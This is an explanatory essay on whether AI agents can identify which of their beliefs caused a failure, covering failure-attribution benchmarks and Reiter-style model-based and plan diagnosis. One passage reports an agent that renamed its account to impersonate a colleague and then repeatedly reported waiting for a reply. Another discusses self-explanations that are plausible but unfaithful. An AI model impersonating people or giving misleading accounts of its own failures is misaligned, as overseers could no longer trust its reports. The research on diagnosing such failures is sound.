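# Can AI agents reliably diagnose which of their own beliefs caused a failure?

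## What does it mean for a belief to cause a failure?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to reach a goal. Most agents today are language models with tools, meaning that some of the text the model writes runs as commands that search the web, edit a file or send a message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. A *plan* is the sequence of actions that the agent expects will reach its goal. An *observation* is what the agent receives after an action, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The *trajectory* is the full record, in order, of the agent's messages, actions and observations during one run.

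Every plan depends on *beliefs*, things the agent takes to be true when it acts. If one of them is false, the plan can fail even though each step follows sensibly from the one before. An agent that finds the false belief could correct it and carry on, but if it misidentifies which belief is false, it will change a true one and leave the error in place.

### A failed sales report

Suppose an agent must publish a company's monthly sales report as a web page. It opens a file of sales, adds up the amounts, builds a table and uploads it. It relies on four beliefs:

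- **b1:** the sales file is the latest version.
- **b2:** the amounts in the file are in euros.
- **b3:** an upload replaces the old page.
- **b4:** the client list is current.

After the upload, the report's total differs from the total in the accounting ledger, and the published page shows last month's row count.

The two observations are not enough to tell which belief was false. A stale sales file (b1) could explain both by itself. Two errors together could also explain them. Amounts in dollars (b2) would make the total wrong, and an upload that saved a second page beside the old one (b3) would leave last month's table showing. Whether the client list (b4) matters depends on what the agent used it for.

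### Three senses of "belief"

In a classical belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a belief is an explicit entry. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995), which applies the design to air-traffic management, uses "beliefs" for the component that represents the state of the environment and that the system updates after each act of sensing. This component may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. The four beliefs about the sales report could be four such entries, and a diagnostic program could check them one by one.

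Explicit entries also make an agent's choices easy to explain. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), an example agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card. When asked why, it gives a goal (coffee from the kitchen), three beliefs (it has its own card, a staff card is available, and a colleague with a coffee machine is out of the office) and two preferences. An algorithm extracts these from the tree of goals and plans that specifies the agent's behaviour, so the choice depended on the beliefs in the answer. Yet even a BDI agent relies on some assumptions that have no entry. Rao and Georgeff mention unstated assumptions in the implementation that sometimes turn out to be false, such as assumptions about a sensor's accuracy. Belief b3 could easily be one of these, since whoever wrote the upload routine may have assumed that it overwrites without recording the assumption.

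For a language model, a belief may instead be a statement in its *context*, the text the model receives as input at a given step. This includes instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier messages. If the agent writes "amounts are in euros" into its plan, a reader can find the sentence and later steps can build on it, but they don't have to be consistent with it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with an explicit belief store, since a small change in the context can redirect what a language model does without any trackable change of belief. Many beliefs are also never written down. An agent that adds up a column and puts a euro sign in front of the total has acted on b2 even if it never mentioned currency.

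That leaves beliefs that an observer infers from behaviour or from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. On one philosophical view, a system has a belief if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this view to measure models' beliefs. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, such as whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single number per case, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. The predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models,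 and much less often for weaker ones. So "belief" is a useful concept for strong models, at least when only one yes-or-no unknown is at stake, though an agent's plan usually depends on many.

To read a belief from activations, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations, for instance, whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. They propose that internal states should meet four conditions to count as belief-like. The states should track the truth (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and help determine the output (use). The last condition matters most for diagnosis, because information in the activations that doesn't affect the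 choice of action cannot have caused a failure.

These senses of belief can conflict within a single decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on finding its way through a small maze drawn in text. In three failures that it examines, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared probes with the models' verbal answers in games with hidden information, such as a variant of poker. The probes were more accurate on four of the five quantities tested. The models still did not make good use of the beliefs that the probes decoded. Playing optimally on those beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95 per cent of games.

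Part of the explanation is that the methods measure different things. A model may produce a verbal report through a different process from the one that led to its action. A probe finds whatever information it can be trained to extract, and Sobotka and colleagues trained theirs to predict the truth, which gives it an advantage when the methods are compared on accuracy. Both experiments also used models well below the current frontier, and Smolin and Wilder found that answers and decisions are more consistent with each other in stronger models.

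The disagreement means there may be no false belief to find. Okcu and colleagues point out that a bad action can come from a wrong picture of the situation, from a preference for the wrong outcome, or from correct information that the agent didn't act on. If the sales agent had noted that the amounts were in dollars but still added them up as euros, changing its notes would not fix the error.

### From the belief to the symptom

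A false belief does harm when the agent acts on it, and the harm often becomes visible only later. In the sales case, the agent might wrongly believe that the amounts are in euros and add them up without converting them. The *symptom* is the mismatch with the ledger.

Wang and colleagues describe a real run with a longer causal chain. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else, addressed to Alex, and waited. For 81 turns it reported that no reply had come, until the run ended without the task being done. The agent waited because it falsely believed that Alex had received the question. But that belief resulted from its earlier wrong actions, so a diagnosis that stopped at the belief would miss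 how the failure began.

Responding to a failure involves four separate tasks. *Detection* is noticing that the run has failed or is failing, as when the agent sees that the totals differ. *Localisation* is finding the belief or step that caused the failure. Researchers call this *failure attribution* when the task is to identify the responsible agent and step. *Classification* is naming the type of error, such as "wrong unit" or "incorrect verification". *Repair* is replacing the false belief and redoing whatever depended on it.

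An agent can succeed at one of these and still fail at the next. Wang and colleagues used Claude, a language model, to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. Something flagged a deviation in 29 of the runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the same loop returned in another form. The failure labels were also a poor guide to where errors started. The label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 runs, but the errors in those runs had started in five different ways, including bad decisions, invented facts and garbled handoffs between agents. No human checked the annotations for agreement, so the exact counts are uncertain, but each record points to a specific place in the trajectory that a reader can inspect.

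### The counterfactual test

Saying that a belief caused a failure is a claim about how the run would have gone without that belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis held that a cause makes a difference, in that at least some of its effects would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. Applied to the sales report, the test keeps everything up to the point where the agent took the amounts to be in euros, replaces that belief with the true currency, and lets the run continue. If the report then comes out right, the false belief was a cause. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers a forest fire with both a dropped match and a lightning strike, either of which would have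 burned the forest. The forest would still have burned without the match, or without the lightning, so neither passes the test. Likewise, if the sales file was both stale and in dollars, correcting only one error leaves the total wrong. Halpern's definition treats the two together as the cause and each as part of it. Language models can also produce different runs from the same starting point, so Lewis's version for chance events suits them better. In that version, a belief is a cause if the failure would have been much less likely without it.

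Benchmarks for failure attribution apply the test to steps rather than beliefs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the *decisive step*. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected, everything before it unchanged, and the later actions adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Assuming correct later actions is generous, because in a run with two unrelated mistakes it also repairs the second, so the failure is attributed entirely to the first.

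The *origin step* is the earliest step at which the error that led to the failure entered the run. It often differs from the decisive step, although in theory the two should frequently coincide, since correcting the first mistake usually saves the run. Wang and colleagues compared their origin steps with the human labels in 88 Who&When runs. The two matched in 40 runs, the origin came earlier in 37, and it came later in 11. Where the origin was earlier, the plan or a list of facts usually contained the wrong assumption already, and the agent acted on it at the marked step. Anyone searching for false beliefs should therefore focus more on the origin step.

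Definitions of the decisive step also differ. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places it at the point where failure becomes inevitable. If the sales agent writes "euros" at step 2 and skips its scheduled currency check at step 5, the error originates at step 2, but this definition selects step 5, where the agent missed its chance to recover. *DeFA* (2026), a method for failure attribution, gives a smaller example in which an error appears later than its source. One agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting wrong count appears at step 19. The method selects step 16, as does the human label.

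### Faithful and plausible explanations

The easiest way to diagnose a failure is to ask the agent what went wrong. Its answer, a *self-explanation*, is *faithful* if it names what actually caused the behaviour and *plausible* if it convinces the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stress that an explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will rely on it.

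The sales agent might write, "I assumed the amounts were in euros." This is plausible because currency mix-ups are common, but it could be wrong in two ways. The amounts may have been in euros, so the assumption was correct and the agent is mistaken about the world. Or they were in dollars, but the agent copied a ready-made total from elsewhere and never relied on the currency, so it is mistaken about itself. Checking the file can reveal the first mistake. The second is harder to catch because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

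### What "reliably" would require

A reliable diagnosis has to name the belief that caused the failure, and a plausible guess is not enough. When several beliefs were false, it has to name all of them. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. Earlier work looked for a single step, but *FALAT* (2026), another attribution method, allows for multiple faults by looking for a smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to restore the expected result.

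The agent must also say when the evidence is not enough to identify the cause. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the published logs, which contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. A confident answer in these cases is a guess, even if it matches the label. In the sales report example, an agent that blamed the stale file would also have to say that a currency error together with a failed replacement fits the same two observations, and that the file's date is worth checking before changing anything.

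## How does model-based diagnosis find faulty assumptions?

Model-based diagnosis finds the faulty parts of a system by comparing a model's predictions with observations. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to troubleshoot electronic circuits. But it applies to any assumptions that together lead to a prediction, including the four beliefs behind the failed sales report. From those beliefs and the two observations, a program can derive both possible explanations of the failure.

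### Reiter's theory

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the method its standard formal basis. Expert systems of the time, such as the medical program MYCIN, relied on specialists' rules of thumb, for example that a certain symptom usually has a certain cause. Reiter's theory needs only a description of how the system should behave and observations of how it behaved. That suits an agent with a new plan, since nobody has a record of how that plan tends to fail.

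In this theory, a *system* consists of a *system description* and a finite list of *components*. The system description, SD, is a set of logical sentences about how the parts behave and connect. The components are the parts that might be faulty. The *observations*, OBS, are further sentences that record what happened. The symbol AB means "abnormal", so ¬AB(c) is the assumption that component c works normally. A typical sentence about a circuit is "if x is an AND gate and x is not abnormal, then x outputs 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1", which doesn't specify what an abnormal gate does.

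A set C of components is a *conflict set* if its members cannot all be normal given the observations. Formally, C is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c in C} is inconsistent.

A set Δ (delta) of components is a *diagnosis* if the contradiction disappears once we take the members of Δ to be abnormal and everything else to be normal:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ} is consistent.

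Blaming every component would usually remove the contradiction too, so Reiter adds a principle of parsimony and accepts only *minimal* sets, where removing any member would bring a contradiction back. More recent work, such as *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026), calls any set that restores consistency a "diagnosis" and Reiter's narrower kind a "minimal diagnosis".

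### The sales report

For the sales report, the components are the four beliefs, and AB(b2) means that b2 is false. The system description needs two sentences:

- If b1 and b2 are true, the report's total equals the total in the ledger.
- If b1 and b3 are true, the published page shows this month's row count.

Suppose the file is the latest version (b1) and its amounts are in euros (b2). Then the agent added up the right figures in the right currency, so its total should match the ledger. It doesn't, so {b1, b2} is a conflict set. The set is also minimal, because a wrong currency could explain the mismatch if we assume only b1, and an outdated file could explain it if we assume only b2.

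If the file is current (b1) and the upload replaced the old page (b3), the page should show this month's row count. It shows last month's, which is different, so {b1, b3} is also a conflict set. Larger sets such as {b1, b2, b4} are conflict sets too, but they add no information because they contain a smaller one.

A diagnosis has to resolve both contradictions. Giving up b1 resolves both, so {b1} is a diagnosis. An agent that keeps b1 must give up both b2, to explain the total, and b3, to explain the row count, so {b2, b3} is the only other minimal diagnosis.

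No minimal conflict contains b4, since neither prediction depends on the client list, but that is not evidence that the list is current. The two conflicts rule out six of the 16 possible true/false combinations of the four beliefs, and b4 is false in five of the ten that remain. An agent that treated b4 as confirmed because no conflict contains it would carry an untested belief into its next plan.

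### Why diagnoses are hitting sets

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Reiter's central theorem is that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

The proof first shows that every diagnosis hits every conflict set. If a diagnosis had no member in some conflict set C, it would leave every component in C normal, which contradicts the observations by the definition of a conflict set. For the other direction, suppose Δ is a minimal hitting set. The components outside Δ can all be normal at once, because otherwise they would form a conflict set that Δ fails to hit. The members of Δ can also all be abnormal at once. Because Δ is minimal, making any one of them normal again would bring back a contradiction, so the normality of the components outside Δ already implies that each member of Δ is abnormal.

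The theorem divides diagnosis into finding conflict sets and finding their hitting sets. Finding conflict sets requires reasoning about the subject, such as currencies or logic gates, but finding hitting sets is a combinatorial problem that works the same way for every subject. The theorem also gives a quick test for a single fault, because a false belief that explains everything by itself must be in every conflict set. In the sales example, only b1 is.

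### Reiter's hitting-set tree

Testing every subset of n components for consistency would take 2ⁿ tests. Reiter's algorithm instead builds a tree and looks for a new conflict only when it needs one. It uses a *theorem prover*, a program that checks whether a set of sentences is contradictory. The algorithm gives the prover a set of components to assume normal, and the prover returns a conflict set from those components or reports that there is none.

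On the sales report the algorithm could run as follows:

1. It assumes that all four beliefs are true. The prover returns {b1, b2}, which becomes the root of the tree, with one branch for b1 and another for b2.
2. On the b1 branch it gives up b1 and tests b2, b3 and b4. The prover finds no contradiction, so {b1} is a diagnosis and the branch ends.
3. On the b2 branch it gives up b2 and tests b1, b3 and b4. The prover returns {b1, b3}, and the branch splits again.
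4. Giving up b1 as well as b2 would produce {b1, b2}. This contains the diagnosis {b1}, so it cannot be minimal, and the algorithm closes the branch without calling the prover.
5. Giving up b3 as well as b2 leaves b1 and b4 to test. The prover finds no contradiction, so {b2, b3} is a diagnosis.

The run takes four calls to the prover. Because the algorithm completes each level of the tree before starting the next, it finds the smallest diagnoses first. A user who considers three simultaneous faults too unlikely to investigate can stop the search after the second level.

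Reiter gave further rules for cutting branches. If two paths give up the same set of components, the algorithm closes one of them. If the prover later returns a conflict that is a proper subset of an earlier one, the algorithm goes back and removes the branches for the components missing from the smaller conflict. Russell Greiner and colleagues showed in 1989 that these rules can together delete a correct diagnosis. Suppose there are four components p, q, r and s, and the prover first returns the conflict {p, q} even though {q} is a conflict by itself. The other conflicts are {q, r}, {p, r} and {q, s}. The algorithm finds the diagnosis {p, q} by giving up p and then q, and it closes the path that gives up q and then p as a duplicate. When the prover later returns {q}, the algorithm removes the whole p branch, which contains the only remaining copy of {p, q}. The correction replaces the tree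 with a graph in which all paths to the same set share one node. Removing a path then deletes the node only if no other path leads there.

### Extracting one minimal conflict

The flaw arises only when the prover returns conflicts larger than necessary, which often happens because a proof of a contradiction may use assumptions it does not need. The simplest remedy is to drop the assumptions one at a time and test after each whether the contradiction remains, which takes one test per assumption.

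QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, usually needs far fewer tests. It splits the list of assumptions in half and tests the first half together with the background facts. If these contradict each other, it discards the second half after one test. Otherwise, it holds the first half fixed and searches the second half for the assumptions needed to produce the contradiction. It then holds those assumptions fixed and searches the first half. Each search keeps splitting its list until a single assumption is left.

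With the sales beliefs in the order b1 to b4, the first half is {b1, b2}. It is contradictory, so QuickXplain immediately discards b3 and b4. It then tests b1 and b2 separately, finds each consistent with the observations, and concludes that both beliefs are needed to produce the conflict.

QuickXplain needs at most about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k tests to find a minimal conflict of size k among n assumptions. For a conflict of four among 1,024 assumptions, that is about 72 tests, while dropping assumptions one by one would take 1,024. The advantage shrinks as conflicts grow, and it hardly matters for a list as short as the sales agent's.

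### The General Diagnostic Engine

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently developed the same account of diagnoses and built it into a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE). GDE records how it derives each prediction and uses that record to find conflicts.

That record is based on *truth maintenance*, an idea from the late 1970s. A truth maintenance system keeps basic assumptions separate from derived statements and stores a justification for every derivation. When two statements contradict each other, the system follows the justifications back to the assumptions responsible, so a program can revise those and leave unrelated conclusions alone. GDE uses an *assumption-based* version, which stores each minimal set of assumptions from which a derived value follows alongside that value. De Kleer and Williams call these sets *environments*.

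Their example is a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2, M3) and two adders (A1, A2). M1 computes X = 3 × 2, M2 computes Y = 2 × 3, and M3 computes Z = 2 × 3. A1 adds X and Y to give the output F, and A2 adds Y and Z to give the output G. Both outputs should be 12, but a technician measures F = 10 and G = 12.

GDE can calculate the intermediate value Y in several ways. It can compute Y from the inputs, which gives 6 if M2 works. It can also work backwards from the measured F: if M1 works then X is 6, and if A1 works too then Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. Working backwards from the measured G gives 6, provided that M3 and A2 work. The record for Y therefore contains:

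| Value of Y | Follows if these components work |
|---|---|
| 6 | {M2} |
| 6 | {A2, M3} |
| 4 | {A1, M1} |

Y cannot be both 4 and 6, so combining the environment for 4 with each environment for 6 gives the two minimal conflicts, {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}. The bookkeeping already contains these conflicts, so no separate search is needed.

The program then updates its diagnoses one conflict at a time. Before any measurement, the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that everything works. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} replaces it with {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. The next conflict is {A1, A2, M1, M3}. GDE keeps {A1} and {M1} because each shares a component with this conflict. {M2} does not, so GDE extends it by each member of the conflict in turn. Two of the four extensions contain {A1} or {M1}, so they are not minimal and GDE removes them. The final list is {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and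 {M2, M3}. De Kleer and Williams also use the components' failure probabilities to choose which quantity to measure next.

The output G = 12 is exactly what a healthy circuit would produce, but it still contributes to a conflict. A correct value also doesn't show that the components that produced it are working. A faulty component may happen to give the right answer on the current inputs, just as an agent can read dollars as euros without consequence if the column contains only zeros. De Kleer and Williams therefore draw no conclusion when two calculated values agree.

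They also distinguish troubleshooting, where the model is right and the device is broken, from *theory formation*, where the model needs correcting to match the world. An agent that diagnoses its own beliefs is closer to theory formation, because the sales file and the web server aren't faulty and only differ from what the agent thought. The mathematics is the same for both uses, but the agent has to take some of its knowledge as fixed to test the rest. In the sales example, the fixed part is the two sentences that link the beliefs to the total and the row count.

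### The same problem in logic

Researchers in automated reasoning study the same structures under other names. A *SAT solver* is a program that looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions, called *clauses*, all true at once. In some problems the clauses divide into *hard* ones, which must hold, and *soft* ones, which the solver may give up. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard ones, although the contradiction disappears if we remove any member. A *minimal correction subset* is a set of soft clauses whose removal makes everything else satisfiable, with no member removed unnecessarily. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, set out how these correspond to diagnosis:

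| In diagnosis | In logic | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| System description and observations | Hard clauses | The two linking sentences, the wrong total and the old row count |
| Assumptions of normality | Soft clauses | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Minimal conflict set | Minimal unsatisfiable subset | {b1, b2} and {b1, b3} |
| Minimal diagnosis | Minimal correction subset | {b1} and {b2, b3} |

A diagnostic program can therefore use general-purpose solvers, such as a *MaxSAT* solver, which satisfies all the hard clauses and as many soft ones as possible. On the sales report, it would drop b1 and keep the other three, which is the diagnosis with the fewest false beliefs. That diagnosis may not be the most likely one. In an office where files are always current and currencies often get mixed up, {b2, b3} might be the better guess.

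### How much it costs

A program can find one minimal diagnosis quickly if the consistency test is fast. It can start by giving up every belief, then restore them one at a time, running one test per belief and keeping each one that causes no contradiction. The beliefs it could not restore form a minimal diagnosis.

Listing every minimal diagnosis can be impossible in practice because there may be too many. Suppose an agent has ten symptoms, each of which produces a conflict among three beliefs, and no belief is in more than one conflict. A minimal diagnosis takes one belief from each conflict, so these 30 beliefs produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal diagnoses. Each additional symptom of this kind triples the number.

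Finding a diagnosis with the fewest members is *NP-hard*. If an algorithm could always do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, it could also be used to solve a large class of other hard problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

The list of all minimal diagnoses can be exponentially long, so researchers measure the time needed to produce it against N, the combined size of the conflict sets and the finished list. No one knows whether an algorithm can always produce the list in time polynomial in N. The best known method, which Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996, takes time N^O(log N / log log N). This *quasi-polynomial* time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

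In October 2026, it briefly looked as though no polynomial-time algorithm could list all minimal hitting sets. In *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, dated 12 October, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) showed how to translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about whether a list of minimal hitting sets is complete. They concluded that no such algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that 3-SAT on n variables needs time exponential in n. Two weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had refuted the hypothesis, as Voss (2026) reported in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

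The translation is still valid, but it no longer supports the conclusion. A polynomial-time listing algorithm would now imply only that 3-SAT can be solved in time of about 2 to the power n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the hypothesis was the reason for thinking this impossible. Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, proved without any such hypothesis that both of the 1996 algorithms take more than polynomial time on some inputs. A different algorithm could still be faster, so the question is open again. According to Voss, Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, so the refutation makes no practical difference to diagnosis.

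### The scale it handles today

Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how hard ordinary problems are. In *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets*, Kabir and Meel (2025) tested their tool, MinHit-ASP, on 3,014 collections of sets from circuits, databases, biology and other fields. With 1,000 seconds and one processor core per collection, it listed every minimal hitting set for 1,948 of them. The best of the five competing methods completed 1,846.

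The size of the individual sets limited Kabir and Meel's tool more than the number of sets did. The tool finished 87 per cent of the collections whose sets had 10 to 100 members on average, but only 32 per cent of those whose sets averaged 100 to 1,000. It finished 494 of the 524 collections with between 10,000 and 100,000 sets, though only 9 of the 69 with between one and ten million. An agent whose failure produces a handful of conflicts, each among a few beliefs, is far below these limits. But the tool is given its sets, so the experiment measures only the combinatorial half of diagnosis and not how hard the conflicts were to find.

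Model-based diagnosis can also be used to debug software. Orvalho and colleagues built CFaults, which looks for faulty statements in C programs. It treats each statement as a component that is assumed to be correct, and each failing test as an observation. They compared it with three other diagnostic tools on versions of an industrial program and on nearly 1,500 programs from programming exercises. CFaults located faults in 31 per cent more programs than BugAssist, 36 per cent more than SNIPER and 15 per cent more than HSD, and it was faster than all three. On a standard set of circuits, however, CFaults was generally slower than HSD and located faults in 6 per cent fewer circuits.

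The gain came from diagnosing all the failing tests together. Orvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a 16-line program that should print the largest of three numbers, but whose three "if" conditions are all wrong. BugAssist diagnoses each failing test separately and then selects the most frequent diagnosis. It returned the line that reads the input and one of the lines that print the output, neither of which is faulty. SNIPER combines the separate diagnoses in every possible way, which produced 1,297 candidates, including the correct one. CFaults puts all the tests into one formula, so any diagnosis it returns must fit them all, and it returns only minimal ones. An agent with several symptoms should likewise look for explanations that cover all of them. If the sales agent explained the total and the row count separately, it might settle on a currency error for one and a stale file for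 the other, although the stale file alone accounts for both.

BugAssist's mistake also shows a weakness of descriptions that cover only normal behaviour. If a tool supposes that the input line is faulty, it can assign any values to the variables and so explain almost any output. In the sales example, a false b1 can likewise explain almost any total, because the description doesn't limit what a stale file might contain. The remedy is to describe the fault as well. Suppose the agent adds "a stale file contains last month's figures", and the report's total doesn't match last month's ledger either. Then b1 can no longer explain the failure alone. The minimal diagnoses become {b2, b3} and {b1, b2}, and both include a currency error.

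### What the method needs

All of these guarantees depend on a correct system description. In the sales example, the description contains the claim that current figures in euros add up to the ledger's total. That claim is false if the ledger leaves out refunds and the sales file includes them. The totals would then differ even if all four beliefs were true, and the agent would still blame {b1} or {b2, b3}.

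Changes over time often cause such errors. De Kleer and Williams assume that measured quantities keep their values and that no component fails intermittently. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) already considered the diagnosis of simple, static devices a solved problem. They thought the real difficulties lay with devices that change over time, are complicated or fail in ways that no one listed. Hipler and colleagues let a component be normal at one moment and abnormal at another, so a diagnosis specifies when each fault occurred. Diagnosing plans requires something similar, because actions change the facts that later steps rely on.

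The list of assumptions must also be complete. Reiter concedes that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, in which current leaks between two wires that should be separate. The theory requires a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail, and a leak between wires is not on it. Likewise, the sales agent assumes that its code adds up the column correctly, but that assumption is not among b1 to b4. If the code skips the last row, no diagnosis will include the true cause.

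The agent can sometimes detect a gap in its list of beliefs, because a diagnosis exists only if the description and the observations are consistent with each other. Suppose the agent checks the file's date and currency and finds both as expected. This establishes b1 and b2 as facts, so the wrong total contradicts the description whatever the agent assumes about b3 and b4, and no diagnosis is left. The agent can then conclude that its description is wrong or that its list is missing something. It gets no such warning as long as any listed belief could still be at fault.

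Finally, the method needs a reliable test of consistency. Reiter's algorithm requires a prover that is *sound*, meaning it reports only real contradictions, and *complete*, meaning it finds every contradiction. No program can decide consistency in every case for first-order logic, the general language Reiter starts from, but exact tests exist for circuits and many other restricted problems.

Missing a real conflict (a failure of completeness) does less damage than inferring a false one (a failure of soundness). De Kleer and Williams point out that if GDE overlooks a conflict, it eliminates fewer candidates than it could, but it never eliminates the correct one. A sales agent that noticed only the wrong total would end up with {b1} and {b2}. If the truth is {b2, b3}, the agent still has to discover that b3 is false. A false conflict, however, can eliminate the correct diagnosis. Suppose that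 the file is stale and everything else is in order, but the agent wrongly decides that b4 alone contradicts the observations. Every diagnosis must then include b4, so the minimal diagnoses become {b1, b4} and {b2, b3, b4}. The correct diagnosis, {b1}, is no longer among them, and the agent will replace a client list that was accurate.

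## Does the method work on failed plans?

Model-based diagnosis applies fairly directly to finding the step that went wrong in a plan. In the mid-2000s, computer scientists Nico Roos, Cees Witteveen and colleagues worked out how to do this by treating the plan as the system and its steps as the components. Finding the false belief behind a failed step is harder, because a plan lists the agent's actions but usually not its beliefs.

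### The plan as a system

In *Models and Methods for Plan Diagnosis*, Roos and Witteveen describe the world with a list of variables, such as the location of a lorry or the contents of a file. A *partial state* gives values to some of the variables and leaves the rest unknown. Each plan step reads some variables and writes others. The values a normal step reads determine the values it writes, but everything an abnormal step writes becomes unknown. A normal step's output is also unknown if any of its inputs is unknown.

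Suppose the agent observes a partial state π at one time and a partial state π′ later. Let Q be a set of steps marked as abnormal, and let π′(Q) be the partial state that the plan predicts for the later time, starting from π, if exactly those steps are abnormal. The definition is then:

Q is a *plan diagnosis* if π′ and π′(Q) agree on every variable that has a known value in both.

If Q is empty, π′(Q) is the prediction for a run in which everything works. When that prediction contradicts the observation, the program marks steps as abnormal until the contradiction is gone. Marking an extra step cannot create a new contradiction, because it only turns predictions into unknowns. As in Reiter's theory, the interesting diagnoses are therefore those with no unnecessary steps.

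The failed sales report can serve as a small case. Leave the four beliefs aside for a moment and take the agent's four steps as the components:

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| s1: open the sales file | the file | data |
| s2: add up the amounts | data | total |
| s3: build the table | data | table |
| s4: upload the table | table | page |

The agent observes only the total and the page, and both differ from the prediction. Marking s2 makes the total unknown, but the plan still predicts a page with this month's rows, so {s2} is not a diagnosis. Marking s1 makes everything unknown and removes both contradictions. There are three minimal diagnoses, and they differ in how much the agent can still predict:

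| Minimal diagnosis | Variables with a predicted value |
|---|---|
| {s1} | none |
| {s2, s3} | data |
| {s2, s4} | data, table |

### Why the fast method picks late steps

A *minimum* diagnosis has the fewest members, here {s1}. A *maximally informative* diagnosis leaves as many variables as possible predictable, here {s2, s4}. Roos and Witteveen prefer the second kind for plans, because an agent halfway through a plan needs to predict how the rest will go. In their example, which has five variables and one wrong value, any one of three steps could explain the failure by itself. Marking the earliest of the three leaves no variable predictable, while marking the latest leaves three predictable.

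The two kinds also differ in cost. Finding a minimum diagnosis is NP-hard for plans too, but a maximally informative diagnosis with no unnecessary members takes only polynomial time. The algorithm lists the variables whose observed values are wrong and works backwards from the end of the plan. On the sales report it does the following:

1. The list of wrong values contains the total and the page.
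2. In the last time slot, s4 wrote the page. The algorithm marks s4 and crosses the page off the list.
3. One slot earlier, s2 wrote the total. The algorithm marks s2 and crosses off the total.
4. The list is empty, so the diagnosis is {s2, s4}.

If a newly marked step makes the inputs of a later marked step unknown, the algorithm removes the later mark as redundant. Finding the minimum diagnosis takes a lot of computation because it requires comparing combinations of steps, which this algorithm never has to do.

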